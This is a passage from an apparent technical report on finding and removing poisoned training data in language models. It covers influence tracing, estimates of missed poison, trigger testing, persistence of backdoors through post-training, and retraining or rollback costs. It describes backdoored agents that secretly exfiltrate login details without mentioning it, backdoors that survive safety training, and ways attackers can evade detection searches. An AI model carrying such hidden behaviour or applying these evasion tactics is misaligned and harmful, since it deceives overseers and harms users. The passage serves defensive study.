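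The fraction of poison identified does not by itself show whether an attack has been stopped. In the correct-label attack on CIFAR-10, finding 19.4% of the poisoned images was enough to stop the attack, while removing the other 80.6% left it working every time, because a few images caused all the damage. To stop the faint-pattern attack, by contrast, the developer had to find nearly every poisoned image.

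The method is also unreliable when it starts from a poisoned training image instead of a bad output. For the correct-label attack on CIFAR-10, starting this way found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked, though the method did succeed on CIFAR-100. Bad outputs are therefore worth collecting even when a poisoned document is already known, and more than one if possible. On a set of larger photographs with the corner patch, starting from ten misclassified images instead of one raised the share of flagged images that were poison from 49% to 67%.

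These results don't transfer directly to language models. Text can't be blurred or rotated, although paraphrasing the prompt might serve the same purpose.

### Influence at the scale of language models

Researchers can now compute influence scores for large amounts of text. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) scored all 365 million passages in the pretraining data of an 8-billion-parameter model. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) compressed the stored gradients enough to search 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) processed 939,343 fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight GPUs, mainly because it computed gradients for only the model's last four blocks.

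At that last rate, processing the 3.2 billion documents in OLMo's training data would take eight GPUs about 140 days, or a thousand GPUs a little more than a day. The actual time could be several times longer, because web pages are often longer than fine-tuning examples and a larger model takes more computation, but a large developer could still afford it.

Accuracy is the bigger problem. Sindlinger and colleagues trained small language models with and without the sentences relevant to a given fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether the sentences with the highest influence scores were the relevant ones. For one grammatical pattern, up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring sentences were relevant. For facts, the best result was 35% in one corpus and 26% in the other, Wikipedia. There, about two-thirds of one method's top results mentioned only half of the fact, such as Paris but not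 France. False claims would probably be about as hard to trace as true ones.

Repetition makes the relevant documents harder for some methods to find. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on invented facts. A leading influence method found the right document about 90% of the time when each fact had one document, but found less than 10% of the right documents when each fact had 50. Another method's success rate fell from 70% to 45%. An ordinary keyword search did well throughout because each invented fact came with distinctive words.

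Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss. If the model already predicts a word with probability *p*, the usual loss multiplies that word's gradient by 1 − *p*, so a word the model predicts with 99% confidence counts for a hundredth of what it otherwise would, even if it is the word that taught the fact. The researchers removed this factor and scored each document by its few most influential words instead of averaging over all of them. Together, these changes raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method. Removing the factor could matter for backdoors, because a model that has learned one well will predict the poisoned text with high confidence.

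Another approach ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activity on them matches its activity on a bad output. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested this by planting backdoors in the fine-tuning data of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They compared the activity at the end of each prompt and the correction the model would need to begin the answer. At least 99.7% of the 250 top-ranked examples were poison, compared with about 5% for a classical influence function. The method relies on the division between prompt and answer in fine-tuning examples. Web pages have no such division, so the method would need changes before it could be used on a pretraining corpus.

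The link between poison and behaviour can also be less obvious than in a backdoor. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gradients could link those answers to the insecure code. When they compared insecure examples with closely matched secure ones, the insecure example scored higher 60% of the time for one model and 87% for another, where guessing would give 50%. If the better result applied to a corpus of 3.2 billion documents, a typical poisoned document would still rank below some 430 million clean ones. Most clean web pages should be easier to distinguish from poison than the matched secure code was, but the list would still be far too long to read.

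Kowal, Paulo and colleagues argue in *Concept Influence* (2026) that starting from a single output is part of the problem, because it tends to return text that merely looks similar. They start instead from a pattern of activity in the model that corresponds to a general trait, such as flattery. A simplified version of their method scored 1,000 examples in 57 seconds, compared with 1,161 seconds for a standard influence function. For now, a developer would do best to narrow the corpus with text searches, which take less compute, and then rank what is left by influence score.

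### Estimating how much is still missing

Researchers who plant the poison know how much there is, so they can calculate exactly what fraction they have found. In a real case, the attacker may be the only one who knows the total. Reading a random sample doesn't help estimate it. If 250 of 3.2 billion documents are poisoned, a sample of a million would most likely contain none of them.

Developers can get an estimate with capture-recapture, a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose one search finds 60 poisoned items, a second finds 50, and 30 items appear in both. The first search had already found 30 of the second search's 50 items, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all the poison, then

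total ≈ 60 × 50 / 30 = 100.

The two searches found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different items, about 80% of the estimated total. Given chance alone, the true total could be between roughly 85 and 115.

The calculation assumes that the searches are independent, meaning that whether one search finds an item doesn't affect the chance that the other does. Two searches for similar wording catch the same easy items, so the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. When the searches cover different material, such as websites in one and code accounts in the other, the estimate is too high.

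An attacker can violate the assumption on purpose. Suppose the attacker plants 100 items with an obvious trigger and 400 in a form that neither search can detect. The searches could still return 60 and 50 items with 30 in common, so the developer would again estimate a total of 100. The true total would be 500, and the searches would have found 80 of them, or 16%. Because many search tools are public, an attacker can test the poison against them before planting it.

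It helps to use two searches that work as differently as possible, such as a string search and a search that starts from the model's bad outputs. Developers can also add harmless imitation poison to a copy of the corpus and count how much of it their searches find. This tests the searches only on poison like the imitation, and they may miss kinds that nobody thought to imitate. It is therefore safer to treat the estimated fraction of poison found as an upper limit than as a measurement.

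### The records an investigation needs

All of these searches depend on records that the developer has to keep from the start.

| Record | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|
| Hash of each document, before and after any rewriting | Finding exact copies, and tracing a rewritten page to its original |
| Web address or account, and date of collection | Finding other material from the same source |
| Snapshot of the exact data used in each training run | Searching what the model learned from, not a later version |
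| List of documents that filters removed | Finding near-copies that reveal more about the attacker |
| Order in which the model saw the data, with copies of the model saved along the way | Finding when the behaviour began |

If a corpus consists of image links, the developer needs to keep a snapshot of the images themselves, except for illegal ones, for which it can keep only the hashes.

The order of the data matters because a developer can test the saved copies of the model one after another. If there are 100 copies at equal intervals and the bad behaviour first appears in the fortieth, the developer can start with the documents seen between the thirty-ninth and fortieth copies, which make up 1% of the data. But poison spread evenly through training, like Gaperon's, may take effect gradually, and the developer would still need to search the documents seen after the fortieth copy. Some influence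 methods also use saved copies. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes one that works with the copies from an existing training run, so the developer doesn't have to train the model again.

Outsiders can do little of this if the developer keeps the corpus secret. OLMoTrace works only for someone with access to all the training data. An outside researcher can search Common Crawl through the public website that Xu and colleagues run, but a match shows only that the developer could have collected the page. The developer's filters may have removed it.

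Companies could let outsiders submit a phrase or a hash and return only the number of matches. This would reveal much less than publishing the corpus. It would also avoid making private or copyrighted text in the training data easier to find, a risk of search tools that Liu and colleagues mention. Without such a service, outsiders can examine only the model. *ToxScreen* (2026) notes that even an auditor with the developer's cooperation may have only the model if the attacker has deleted the poisoned data, and compares methods for recovering the trigger from it.

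## Does poison in the corpus mean that the model is affected?

Poison in the corpus does not always affect the model. Whether it does depends on how much poison the model was trained on and how much of the effect survived later training. In experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models, but more complicated behaviour took far more. Later training on clean data can weaken the effect, remove it or leave it almost intact. A developer who finds poison in a corpus therefore has to test the models trained on it.

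### 250 documents

The main evidence on how many poisoned documents it takes to affect a model comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, for which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch in 2025. The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. The researchers trained each size on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice that much text. They tested each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds for each.

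The backdoor made a model write gibberish after a trigger. To measure this, the researchers had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is, and a value of 100 means roughly that each token had one chance in a hundred. The researchers counted an increase in perplexity of more than 50 as a successful attack.

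The attack succeeded at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, raising perplexity by more than 200, but failed at every size with 100. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet they learned the backdoor from the same number of poisoned documents and at a similar stage of training.

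If a developer finds a few hundred poisoned documents in a corpus of billions, their tiny share of the corpus is no reason to think that the model is unaffected.

When Souly and colleagues added the English-to-German backdoor to a half-trained model of 6.9 billion parameters, the success rate again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. The model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when many of them fell into the same batch, the group of texts a model processes before each update. The researchers suspect that a model has to be updated on poisoned data a certain number of times. In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. With OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples pushed the success rate above 80%, whether the whole dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000.

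These results may not hold for behaviours more complex than writing gibberish or switching language, or for today's largest models, which have far more than 13 billion parameters. A developer who finds fewer than 250 poisoned documents also can't assume that the model is unaffected, because the researchers tested no number between 100 and 250 in the main experiment, and another kind of poison might need fewer documents.

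### Harder behaviour takes more poison

Two studies from 2026 tested whether such small numbers are enough to make an AI agent take a harmful action. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times, varying the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately. The backdoor made the model send a user's login details to an outsider once the date reached a certain year. As in the earlier work, whether the backdoor worked depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. But it never worked with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data.

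Near that boundary, the outcome varied with the random seed. In one setting, four runs that differed only in seed ended with success rates from 23% to 99.7%, although their training losses were almost identical. A developer who knows exactly how many poisoned examples a model saw may therefore still be unable to predict whether the backdoor formed.

The other study, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, poisoned pretraining data and tested whether the model produced a harmful command after all later training. With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor had no effect at any of the three model sizes tested, from 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. When the trigger was a rare string, a 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4% of prompts after 2,500 poisoned documents, 0.8% after 50,000 and 20.0% after about 500,000. These figures again allow 32 attempts per prompt. Each comes from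 a single run, which probably explains why 50,000 documents appeared to have less effect than 2,500.

This doesn't contradict the finding about 250 documents. Souly and colleagues measured a simple backdoor during and at the end of pretraining, whereas the agents had to learn a harder behaviour and keep it through several further training stages. A final score of zero can't show whether a model never learned the backdoor or learned it and then lost it.

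Larger models were also more vulnerable to the same poison. When it made up 0.1% of a fixed corpus, the backdoor with the more common trigger ended up working on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion. But the three runs at 1.7 billion parameters ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%, so a test of one small model is weak evidence about a larger one.

For text that a model merely memorises, the share of the corpus does seem to matter. *Hubble* (2025) describes models of 1 and 8 billion parameters trained on either 100 or 500 billion tokens, with deliberately inserted passages such as biographies. Models memorised a password that appeared once better when it was in the smaller corpus. Backdoors may behave differently because hundreds of documents repeat the same rule, while a password is a single string that the model has no other reason to learn. The size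 of the corpus is therefore some reassurance to a developer who finds one leaked password, but not to one who finds 250 copies of the same trigger.

### Fading under clean training

If a model stops seeing poison before training ends, the clean text that follows may gradually remove the effect. Souly and colleagues tested this by taking models that had the German backdoor and training them on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. They compared three backdoors created with different mixtures of clean and poisoned data, all with success rates near 100% at the start. All three weakened slowly, but one fell faster than another at first and was still the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, the researchers drew no conclusion about which mixtures produce lasting backdoors.

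In another test, five poisoned batches were inserted near the end of a training run of 143,000 batches. The attack's success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. If that pattern holds, the attack weakens mostly in the early steps, and each further drop of the same size takes many more steps than the last.

Clean training also made this backdoor harder to find. Just after the poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German after phrases that only resembled the trigger. The clean training soon stopped these mistakes, while the response to the real trigger faded more slowly. A tester with only a rough idea of the trigger would therefore have had a better chance of finding the backdoor before the clean training.

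Memorised text fades in a similar way. *Memorization Without Overfitting* (2022) reports that models gradually forget passages they don't see again, but that the amount they retain levels off above zero. This floor was higher in larger models and slightly higher for repeated passages. *Hubble* recommends placing sensitive data early in training, so that the model has more time to forget it.

Developers can't rely on that order with poison they haven't found. They usually shuffle their data, so poisoned documents are spread throughout training, and the last one may come just before the end.

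### What survives post-training

Most users never interact with the model that comes out of pretraining. Developers first turn it into a chatbot or an agent through post-training. This usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from example requests and answers, and training on pairs of better and worse answers.

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, were the first to test whether poison from pretraining lasts through both. They trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They tried four attacks:

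| Attack | Trigger | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Write gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeat the user's private prompt | Yes | Survived, and worked better in larger models |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent rise in harmful answers |
| Prefer one product, or state a false fact | No | Survived as a bias towards the planted answer |

The gibberish attack still worked when only 0.001% of the tokens, about a million, were poisoned. In the failed attack, the models often wrote incoherent text when the trigger appeared. They had learned something from the poison, but perhaps weren't capable enough to produce useful harmful answers.

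That failure seemed to conflict with an earlier paper, *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), in which researchers fine-tuned a model from Anthropic's Claude family to behave badly when it saw a trigger, for instance by inserting security flaws into code. According to Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived standard safety training, especially in larger models and in those that reasoned in a hidden scratchpad before answering. But Hubinger and colleagues planted the backdoors after pretraining, with a large amount of malicious data. *Sleeper Agents* shows that safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, but it doesn't show how often poisoned web pages would produce one that strong.

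Souly and colleagues also tested a substitute for safety training. German output stood in for harmful output, so they trained the models with the German backdoor to answer German questions in English. The attack success rate fell almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. This was an easy test for the defence, because the examples directly discouraged the behaviour that the backdoor produced. Real safety training covers many kinds of bad behaviour and may include nothing like the one an attacker chose.

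### Planted preferences

Graf and colleagues, who estimated how often planted comments reach a corpus, also trained models on such text to see how it affected them. For each of three pairs of rival companies (Citroën and Renault, Boeing and Airbus, and Pfizer and Moderna), they wrote short questions and answers that favoured the first company. They mixed 40 of these into the pretraining data of five models and kept 20 for testing.

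The test compared two versions of the same answer with the company names swapped. An unbiased model should prefer the planted version about half the time, and the clean models did so in 51% to 57% of cases. The table shows how many percentage points higher the poisoned models scored when the planted text made up 0.1% of the training tokens.

| Parameters | After pretraining | After instruction tuning | Share of the effect left |
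|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% |

All five models absorbed the preference about equally well, but instruction tuning removed more of it from the larger ones. The percentages differed somewhat with less poison. When poison made up 0.001% of tokens, the largest model kept about a fifth of an 11.2-point shift after instruction tuning.

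After instruction tuning, the largest model still preferred the planted answers by 2 to 3 points more than the clean model did, whether it was trained on the smallest dose of poison or a hundred times as much. With only 60 test questions, a difference that small could be chance. The models are also tiny by current standards, so it would be risky to assume that the effect disappears in one a thousand times larger.

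### Why a trigger can outlast an opinion

Instruction tuning nearly erased the planted preference in Graf's larger models, while the strongest backdoor in *Agentic Backdoors* survived post-training almost unchanged. This is probably partly because a trigger is narrower than a preference. Clean training examples don't contain the trigger, so they never correct how the model responds to it. But a preference for Boeing depends on how the model compares products and answers questions in general, which instruction tuning changes.

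According to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026), a step of clean training weakens a backdoor only if it moves the parameters in a direction that makes the bad behaviour less likely. This would also explain why two of the backdoors did not last. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, which works against a backdoor that makes it comply with them. Teaching a model to answer German questions in English works against a backdoor that makes it write German. In both cases, the training examples did this without containing the trigger.

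Whether an effect is narrow or broad can't fully explain whether it lasts, though, because some broad effects also last. Zhang and colleagues found that planted preferences survived post-training in models of up to 7 billion parameters. They used 100 pairs of products and facts instead of three pairs of companies, as well as different instruction data, and any of these differences might matter. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that text about AI in the pretraining data influenced how well aligned the models were, and that this influence lasted through post-training. Further fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions and Python code left it largely unchanged.

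A developer can therefore use the distinction to make a first guess, but still needs to test the model. Testing for triggers first makes sense, because ordinary post-training is least likely to have dealt with them.

### Testing a model when the poison is in hand

A developer who has some of the poisoned documents can usually identify the trigger and the intended behaviour from them, which is a great advantage over merely suspecting a backdoor. The first step is to read the documents and write down what a model might have learned. For example, if the same odd phrase always comes before a change of language, the developer can test whether that phrase makes the model switch languages.

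The test needs three sets of prompts. The first contains the trigger in contexts that don't appear in the poisoned documents, because a model can complete a memorised page without having a backdoor. The second has the same prompts without the trigger, and the third has similar but false triggers. The developer should also give all three sets to a model that was not trained on the poisoned data. An older model may be suitable, or a copy saved before training reached the first poisoned document. If the bad behaviour is common only in the suspect model and only after the real trigger, the poison is the likely cause.

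A backdoor can respond to strings that never appear in the poisoned documents. In *Agentic Backdoors*, one trigger was a file path containing a company's name. The backdoor worked on 92.2% of prompts with paths that had appeared in the poison and 92.0% with paths that had not. A developer who tested only the exact paths in the poison would have found this backdoor but underestimated how many users could set it off.

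A planted claim or preference has no trigger, so the developer compares the probabilities the model assigns to two answers, as Graf and colleagues did. The answers should be identical except for the names or the disputed fact. This comparison can detect a bias too weak to show up in most written answers. The developer also needs to test a clean model, because models have preferences of their own. A score of 55% is not evidence of poisoning if the clean model also scores 55%.

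Rare behaviour calls for many attempts. If a model shows it in 1% of answers to a prompt, 32 attempts have only a 28% chance of catching it:

1 − 0.99³² ≈ 0.28.

It would take about 300 attempts to raise the chance to 95%, but a developer would usually learn more from trying many different prompts a few times each than from asking the same question 300 times. With the rare trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the harmful command in 1.8% of all answers. If every prompt had been equally likely to produce the command, about 44% of prompts would have done so at least once in 32 attempts. Only 10.5% did, so the successes came mostly from a minority of prompts.

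It also matters which version of the model the developer tests. The 1.7-billion-parameter agent model with the more common trigger showed the behaviour on only 2.9% of prompts after pretraining, but on 55.9% after instruction tuning. The base model hadn't yet learned the chat format used in the test, so the backdoor had little chance to appear. A developer who cleared the base model on that evidence would have passed a backdoored model to everyone who later fine-tuned it. It is safer to test the base model in plain text and every later version in the format its users see.

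A developer has to examine an agent's actions as well as its replies. The models that Pallakonda and colleagues poisoned uploaded the login details but never mentioned this in the standard tests, so a reader of the conversations would have seen only the legitimate work. Before fine-tuning, the same kind of model mentioned the upload over 90% of the time when the researchers placed it in the conversation.

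Training a small test model on the suspect documents alone can miss an effect that appears when they are mixed with other data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model told to speak German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in response to prompts containing the name Michael. The lists contained no German, and another copy of the model fine-tuned on them alone never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists to the training data, the fine-tuned model answered in German to 72.0% of prompts that mentioned Michael, and to none that didn't.

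Their explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the poisoned data, so that data doesn't show which of them goes with German. Ordinary lists without the name show that German doesn't go with the task. Adding unrelated text instead of similar clean examples didn't produce the effect. Anyone who trains a model to test suspect documents should therefore mix them with clean documents of the same kind, in various proportions. Even then, a harmless result from a small model is weak evidence about a larger one.

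A negative result covers only the poison that the developer knows about, since documents still undiscovered may use a different trigger.

### Why ordinary evaluations miss a backdoor

Before releasing a model, developers already run large sets of tests, including exams, coding problems and harmful requests. A backdoored model passes them because the questions don't contain the trigger. If the trigger is three unusual Latin words, adding many more questions of the same kind won't reveal the backdoor.

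In three studies, tests without the trigger showed little or no difference between poisoned and clean models. Souly and colleagues found no difference larger than one percentage point between a poisoned model and its clean counterpart on eight standard benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues could not distinguish models with the gibberish backdoor from clean ones by the perplexity of their answers unless the prompt contained the trigger. In *SilentCall*, a poisoned 4-billion-parameter model chose the right tool command for 88.0% of ordinary requests, against 87.7% for a model fine-tuned the same way without poison. Benchmarks meant to measure alignment didn't distinguish the two models either. When a request contained the trigger, the poisoned model added the harmful command 99.6% of the time.

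Ordinary evaluations can still catch poorly made backdoors. When Pallakonda and colleagues used more poisoned examples than clean ones, most of the resulting models also misbehaved on more than 2% of requests without the trigger. This result may not apply to a web corpus, where clean text outnumbers poison by thousands or millions to one. Ordinary evaluations are more useful for finding planted claims, which need no trigger, but only if they include questions about the right subject.

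### Does malware text harm a model?

The most direct test would be to train two models, one with malware in its data and one without, and compare them. None of the experiments above included this comparison, so the evidence is indirect.

One possible harm is a general loss of quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a known share of the training tokens and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They found that

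relative increase in perplexity ≈ C × εᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a depend on the model and the stage of training. Unlike a simple backdoor, this damage depends on the share of bad data, so a larger clean corpus does dilute it.

The files that BigCode's scanner flagged made up 0.009% of The Stack v2. If the formula holds at such low levels, they would do about 1/110 as much damage as 1% corrupted text if a is 1, and about 1/11 as much if a is 0.5. The true effect is probably even smaller, because most malware is working code that a model can learn ordinary programming from.

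A more serious worry is that a model might produce malicious code for users who didn't ask for it. *Agentic Backdoors* reports that models trained on ordinary web text without the planted documents never produced the harmful command, even when the prompt contained the trigger. When the planted documents showed the command only in sample conversations, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced it on 3.2% of prompts with the more common trigger, compared with 92.7% when the documents stated outright that the trigger called for the command. Malware collected by accident rarely comes with such an explicit rule, so it is unlikely to create a backdoor.

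A model could also become better at writing malware on request, as the developers of StarCoder feared. That seems plausible, because models learn other kinds of code from examples, but many of the same techniques also appear in security tutorials and legitimate software. The experiments with insecure code are a weaker reason for concern, because the model in them trained mainly on bad code, whereas bad code is only a ten-thousandth of the pretraining corpus.

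A developer can at least check for memorisation by giving the model the first half of a flagged file and seeing whether it completes the rest. Widely copied files are worth trying first because models memorise repeated text more readily. If the model can reproduce working malware, deleting the file from the corpus won't stop the already trained model from doing so.

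## What does retraining repair, and what does it cost?

Retraining from scratch on a cleaned corpus removes the influence of every document the developer deleted. Any poison the developer missed stays in the training data, and a few hundred such documents can be enough for a backdoor. Retraining takes from about 14,000 chip-hours for a 13-billion-parameter model to hundreds of millions of chip-hours for the largest known training run. Saving earlier copies of the model, or training separate parts on separate data, can reduce the compute needed to remove poison, but neither helps much when the poison is scattered through the whole corpus.

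### Why researchers judge other repairs against retraining

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, and each step starts from the result of the one before. A poisoned document seen early therefore affects every later step, and nobody has a practical way to subtract that effect from the finished model. Training is also partly random, so two runs on the same data usually end with different parameters. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines a removal method as successful if it produces each possible model with the same probability as training without the data. Retraining without the data meets this definition automatically. The survey *SoK* (2026) classes retraining as exact unlearning, and researchers judge methods that need less computation by how close they come to retraining.

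This standard comes from privacy law, where the person requesting deletion identifies the data. A developer removing poisoned data has to find it first, and the retrained model will learn the same behaviour again from any that remains in the corpus.

In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) added a small white patch to 500 of the 50,000 training images for an image classifier and gave those images a wrong label. They then deleted between 10% and 100% of the poisoned images and retrained. Deleting 80% did not remove the backdoor, because the remaining 100 images kept it working. In another test, they swapped labels between cats and dogs, and each further deletion improved the retrained model. Partial cleaning can thus reduce ordinary errors in the data while leaving a backdoor as strong as before.

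### When finding 90% is not enough

Suppose that an attacker has planted 2,500 documents with the same trigger. A developer who finds 90% of them and retrains leaves 250 in the corpus, the number that produced a backdoor at every model size Souly and colleagues tested. To get down to 100, which failed at every size, the developer has to find 96%. The general formula is

identified fraction needed = 1 − (documents that can safely remain / documents planted).

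| Documents planted | Identified fraction that leaves 250 | Identified fraction that leaves 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50% | 80% |
| 2,500 | 90% | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99% | 99.6% |

The example assumes that the backdoor is as simple as writing gibberish after a trigger. More complicated behaviour took far more poison in other experiments, so the developer could miss more poisoned documents without harm. The example also assumes that the missed documents are scattered at random, have the same trigger and work as well as those the developer found. If the attacker had divided the 2,500 documents equally among ten triggers, finding a random 60% would already leave only about 100 for each trigger.

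Developers also tend to overestimate how much of the poisoned data they have identified, so one who calculates 96% may have found only 90%. The retrained model therefore needs the same trigger tests as the old one before it goes into use.

### The cost of a full run

A common rule for estimating the compute that training takes is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The largest models in the 250-document experiment had 13 billion parameters and trained on 260 billion tokens, so repeating one of those runs takes

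6 × (13 × 10⁹) × (260 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10²² operations.

A chip that sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would need about 14,000 hours, or 19 months. A thousand such chips would finish in 14 hours.

That speed is slightly optimistic. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) reports pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens in three days, using 512 Nvidia H100 chips. By the same rule, each chip sustained about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. At that rate, the 13-billion-parameter model would take nearly 18,000 chip-hours.

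The largest training run known to the research institute Epoch AI, for the model Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 25,000 times as many as in the example. At the original speed, repeating it would take about 350 million chip-hours, or nearly five months on 100,000 chips. If an hour on one chip costs $2 (an assumed price), retraining costs about $28,000 for the smaller model and $700 million for Grok 4. The newest models have probably taken even more compute, because training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

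After repeating pretraining, the developer must also repeat post-training. It can reuse the example answers and human ratings, but it has to run the training and safety tests again. If post-training took a tenth as much compute as a pretraining run of Grok 4's size, it would add 35 million chip-hours to the 350 million for pretraining. If it took as much as pretraining, the total would be about 700 million. If Epoch AI's estimate already includes post-training, the total stays at 350 million.

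Many companies could afford 14,000 chip-hours to repair a model that their customers rely on, so *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026), another survey, is too sweeping when it calls even partial retraining prohibitively expensive for models with billions of parameters. The description is fair for the largest models, at least if the developer wants to repeat the run at once. But developers train successors anyway, and leaving known poison out of the next run costs almost nothing extra. It is harder to decide whether the old model can stay in use until the new one is ready.

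### Going back to a saved copy

In a rollback, the developer returns to a copy of the model saved before it saw the bad data and continues training from there on cleaned data. How much this saves depends on when the first bad document appeared. If *m* bad documents lie at random among *T* positions in the training order, the first one appears on average at position

(T + 1) / (m + 1).

A single poisoned document appears halfway through training on average, so rolling back to a copy of the model saved before it avoids repeating half the run. With 250 poisoned documents, the first appears on average 0.4% of the way through, so the developer has to repeat 99.6% of the training. The saved copies may also be far apart, in which case the developer has to restart from even earlier.

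*Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) uses this formula to explain the results of a series of rollbacks, all in short additional training runs on existing models. The rollback repeated 41% of the steps when the 203 examples to be deleted lay close together late in the run, but started from the beginning when 1,013 examples were scattered at random. For a model with 2.8 billion parameters, the repeat took 3,136 seconds, compared with 3,183 for the original run.

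The repeated runs matched, bit for bit, separate runs in which the deleted examples had no effect. This required a log of the data order, random seeds and learning rates, which for the 2.8-billion-parameter model was less than a thousandth the size of one saved copy. Abdullah X tested the method only on single chips. To remove a backdoor, a developer doesn't need an exact match, but does need the saved copy and a record of when each document appeared in training.

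Rollback works best when the developer added the poisoned source late in training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models on 500 billion tokens, mostly web text, and then on 50 billion tokens with a larger share of instructive and specialised material. If the poison were only in those last 50 billion tokens, a developer who rolled back would repeat 9% of the training.

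When poison is scattered through the corpus, a developer might settle for undoing most of the model's exposure to it. If 250 poisoned documents are evenly spread, the model has trained on 100 of them by 40% of the run. Continuing on clean data from that point would repeat 60% of the run, instead of the 99.6% needed to go back to before the first poisoned document. This approach is based on the finding that 100 documents were too few to create a simple backdoor, and it would need testing before anyone relied on it. It also saves very little retraining if the attacker planted 2,500 documents, because the model would have trained on 100 of them by 4% of the run.

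### Training on separate shards

Another way to reduce the retraining needed for removal is to limit in advance how much of the model each document can affect. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a method called SISA, which divides the training data into parts called shards and trains an independent model on each. The models then vote on every answer. To delete an item, the developer retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Each model trains on its shard in successive slices, and the developer saves a copy of the model before each one, so retraining can start from the slice where the item first appeared.

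They tested it with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Items deleted | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 points |
| House numbers in photographs | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 points |
| ImageNet, a large collection of photographs | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 points |

Accuracy drops because each model learns from only one shard, a twentieth of the data, and the drop is larger on difficult tasks. Starting every model from a shared one already trained on other images reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNet to about 2 points. This helps little with a pretraining corpus, because poison in the data used to train the shared starting model would affect every shard's model.

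Sharding quickly loses its speed advantage when deletions are scattered. With 20 shards, 8 randomly placed items affect about 34% of the shards on average, and 39 items affect about 86%. With 250 items, the developer would almost certainly have to retrain all 20 models. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once there are about three deletions per shard. To leave half the shards untouched by 250 scattered documents, a developer would need about 360 shards, and would then have to run that many weak models to answer each question.

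Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for privacy and did not aim to address poisoning, but the method might offer some protection before anyone finds the poison. If 250 poisoned documents fall at random into 20 shards, each model trains on only about 12 or 13 of them, far fewer than the 100 that failed to produce a backdoor in a language model. An attacker would need many times more documents to win the models' vote. This doesn't help with an existing model, because the developer has to choose the shards before training.

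### Modules that a developer can remove

FlexOlmo avoids some of the accuracy loss by giving its parts a common base. Shi and colleagues first trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens of public web text. They then trained seven modules, each on about 50 billion tokens of a particular kind, such as news, code or mathematics. They kept the public model fixed during this stage, so the modules learned to work with it and, through it, with one another. In the finished model, a component called a router selects which modules process each token.

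Removing a module removes everything the model learned from that module's data, without further training. When Shi and colleagues took out the news module, the model became worse at writing news but stayed about as good at most other tasks. A smaller version with four modules averaged 47.8 on a set of benchmarks. A similar model trained on all the data together scored 46.3 with the same compute and 51.5 with twice as much.

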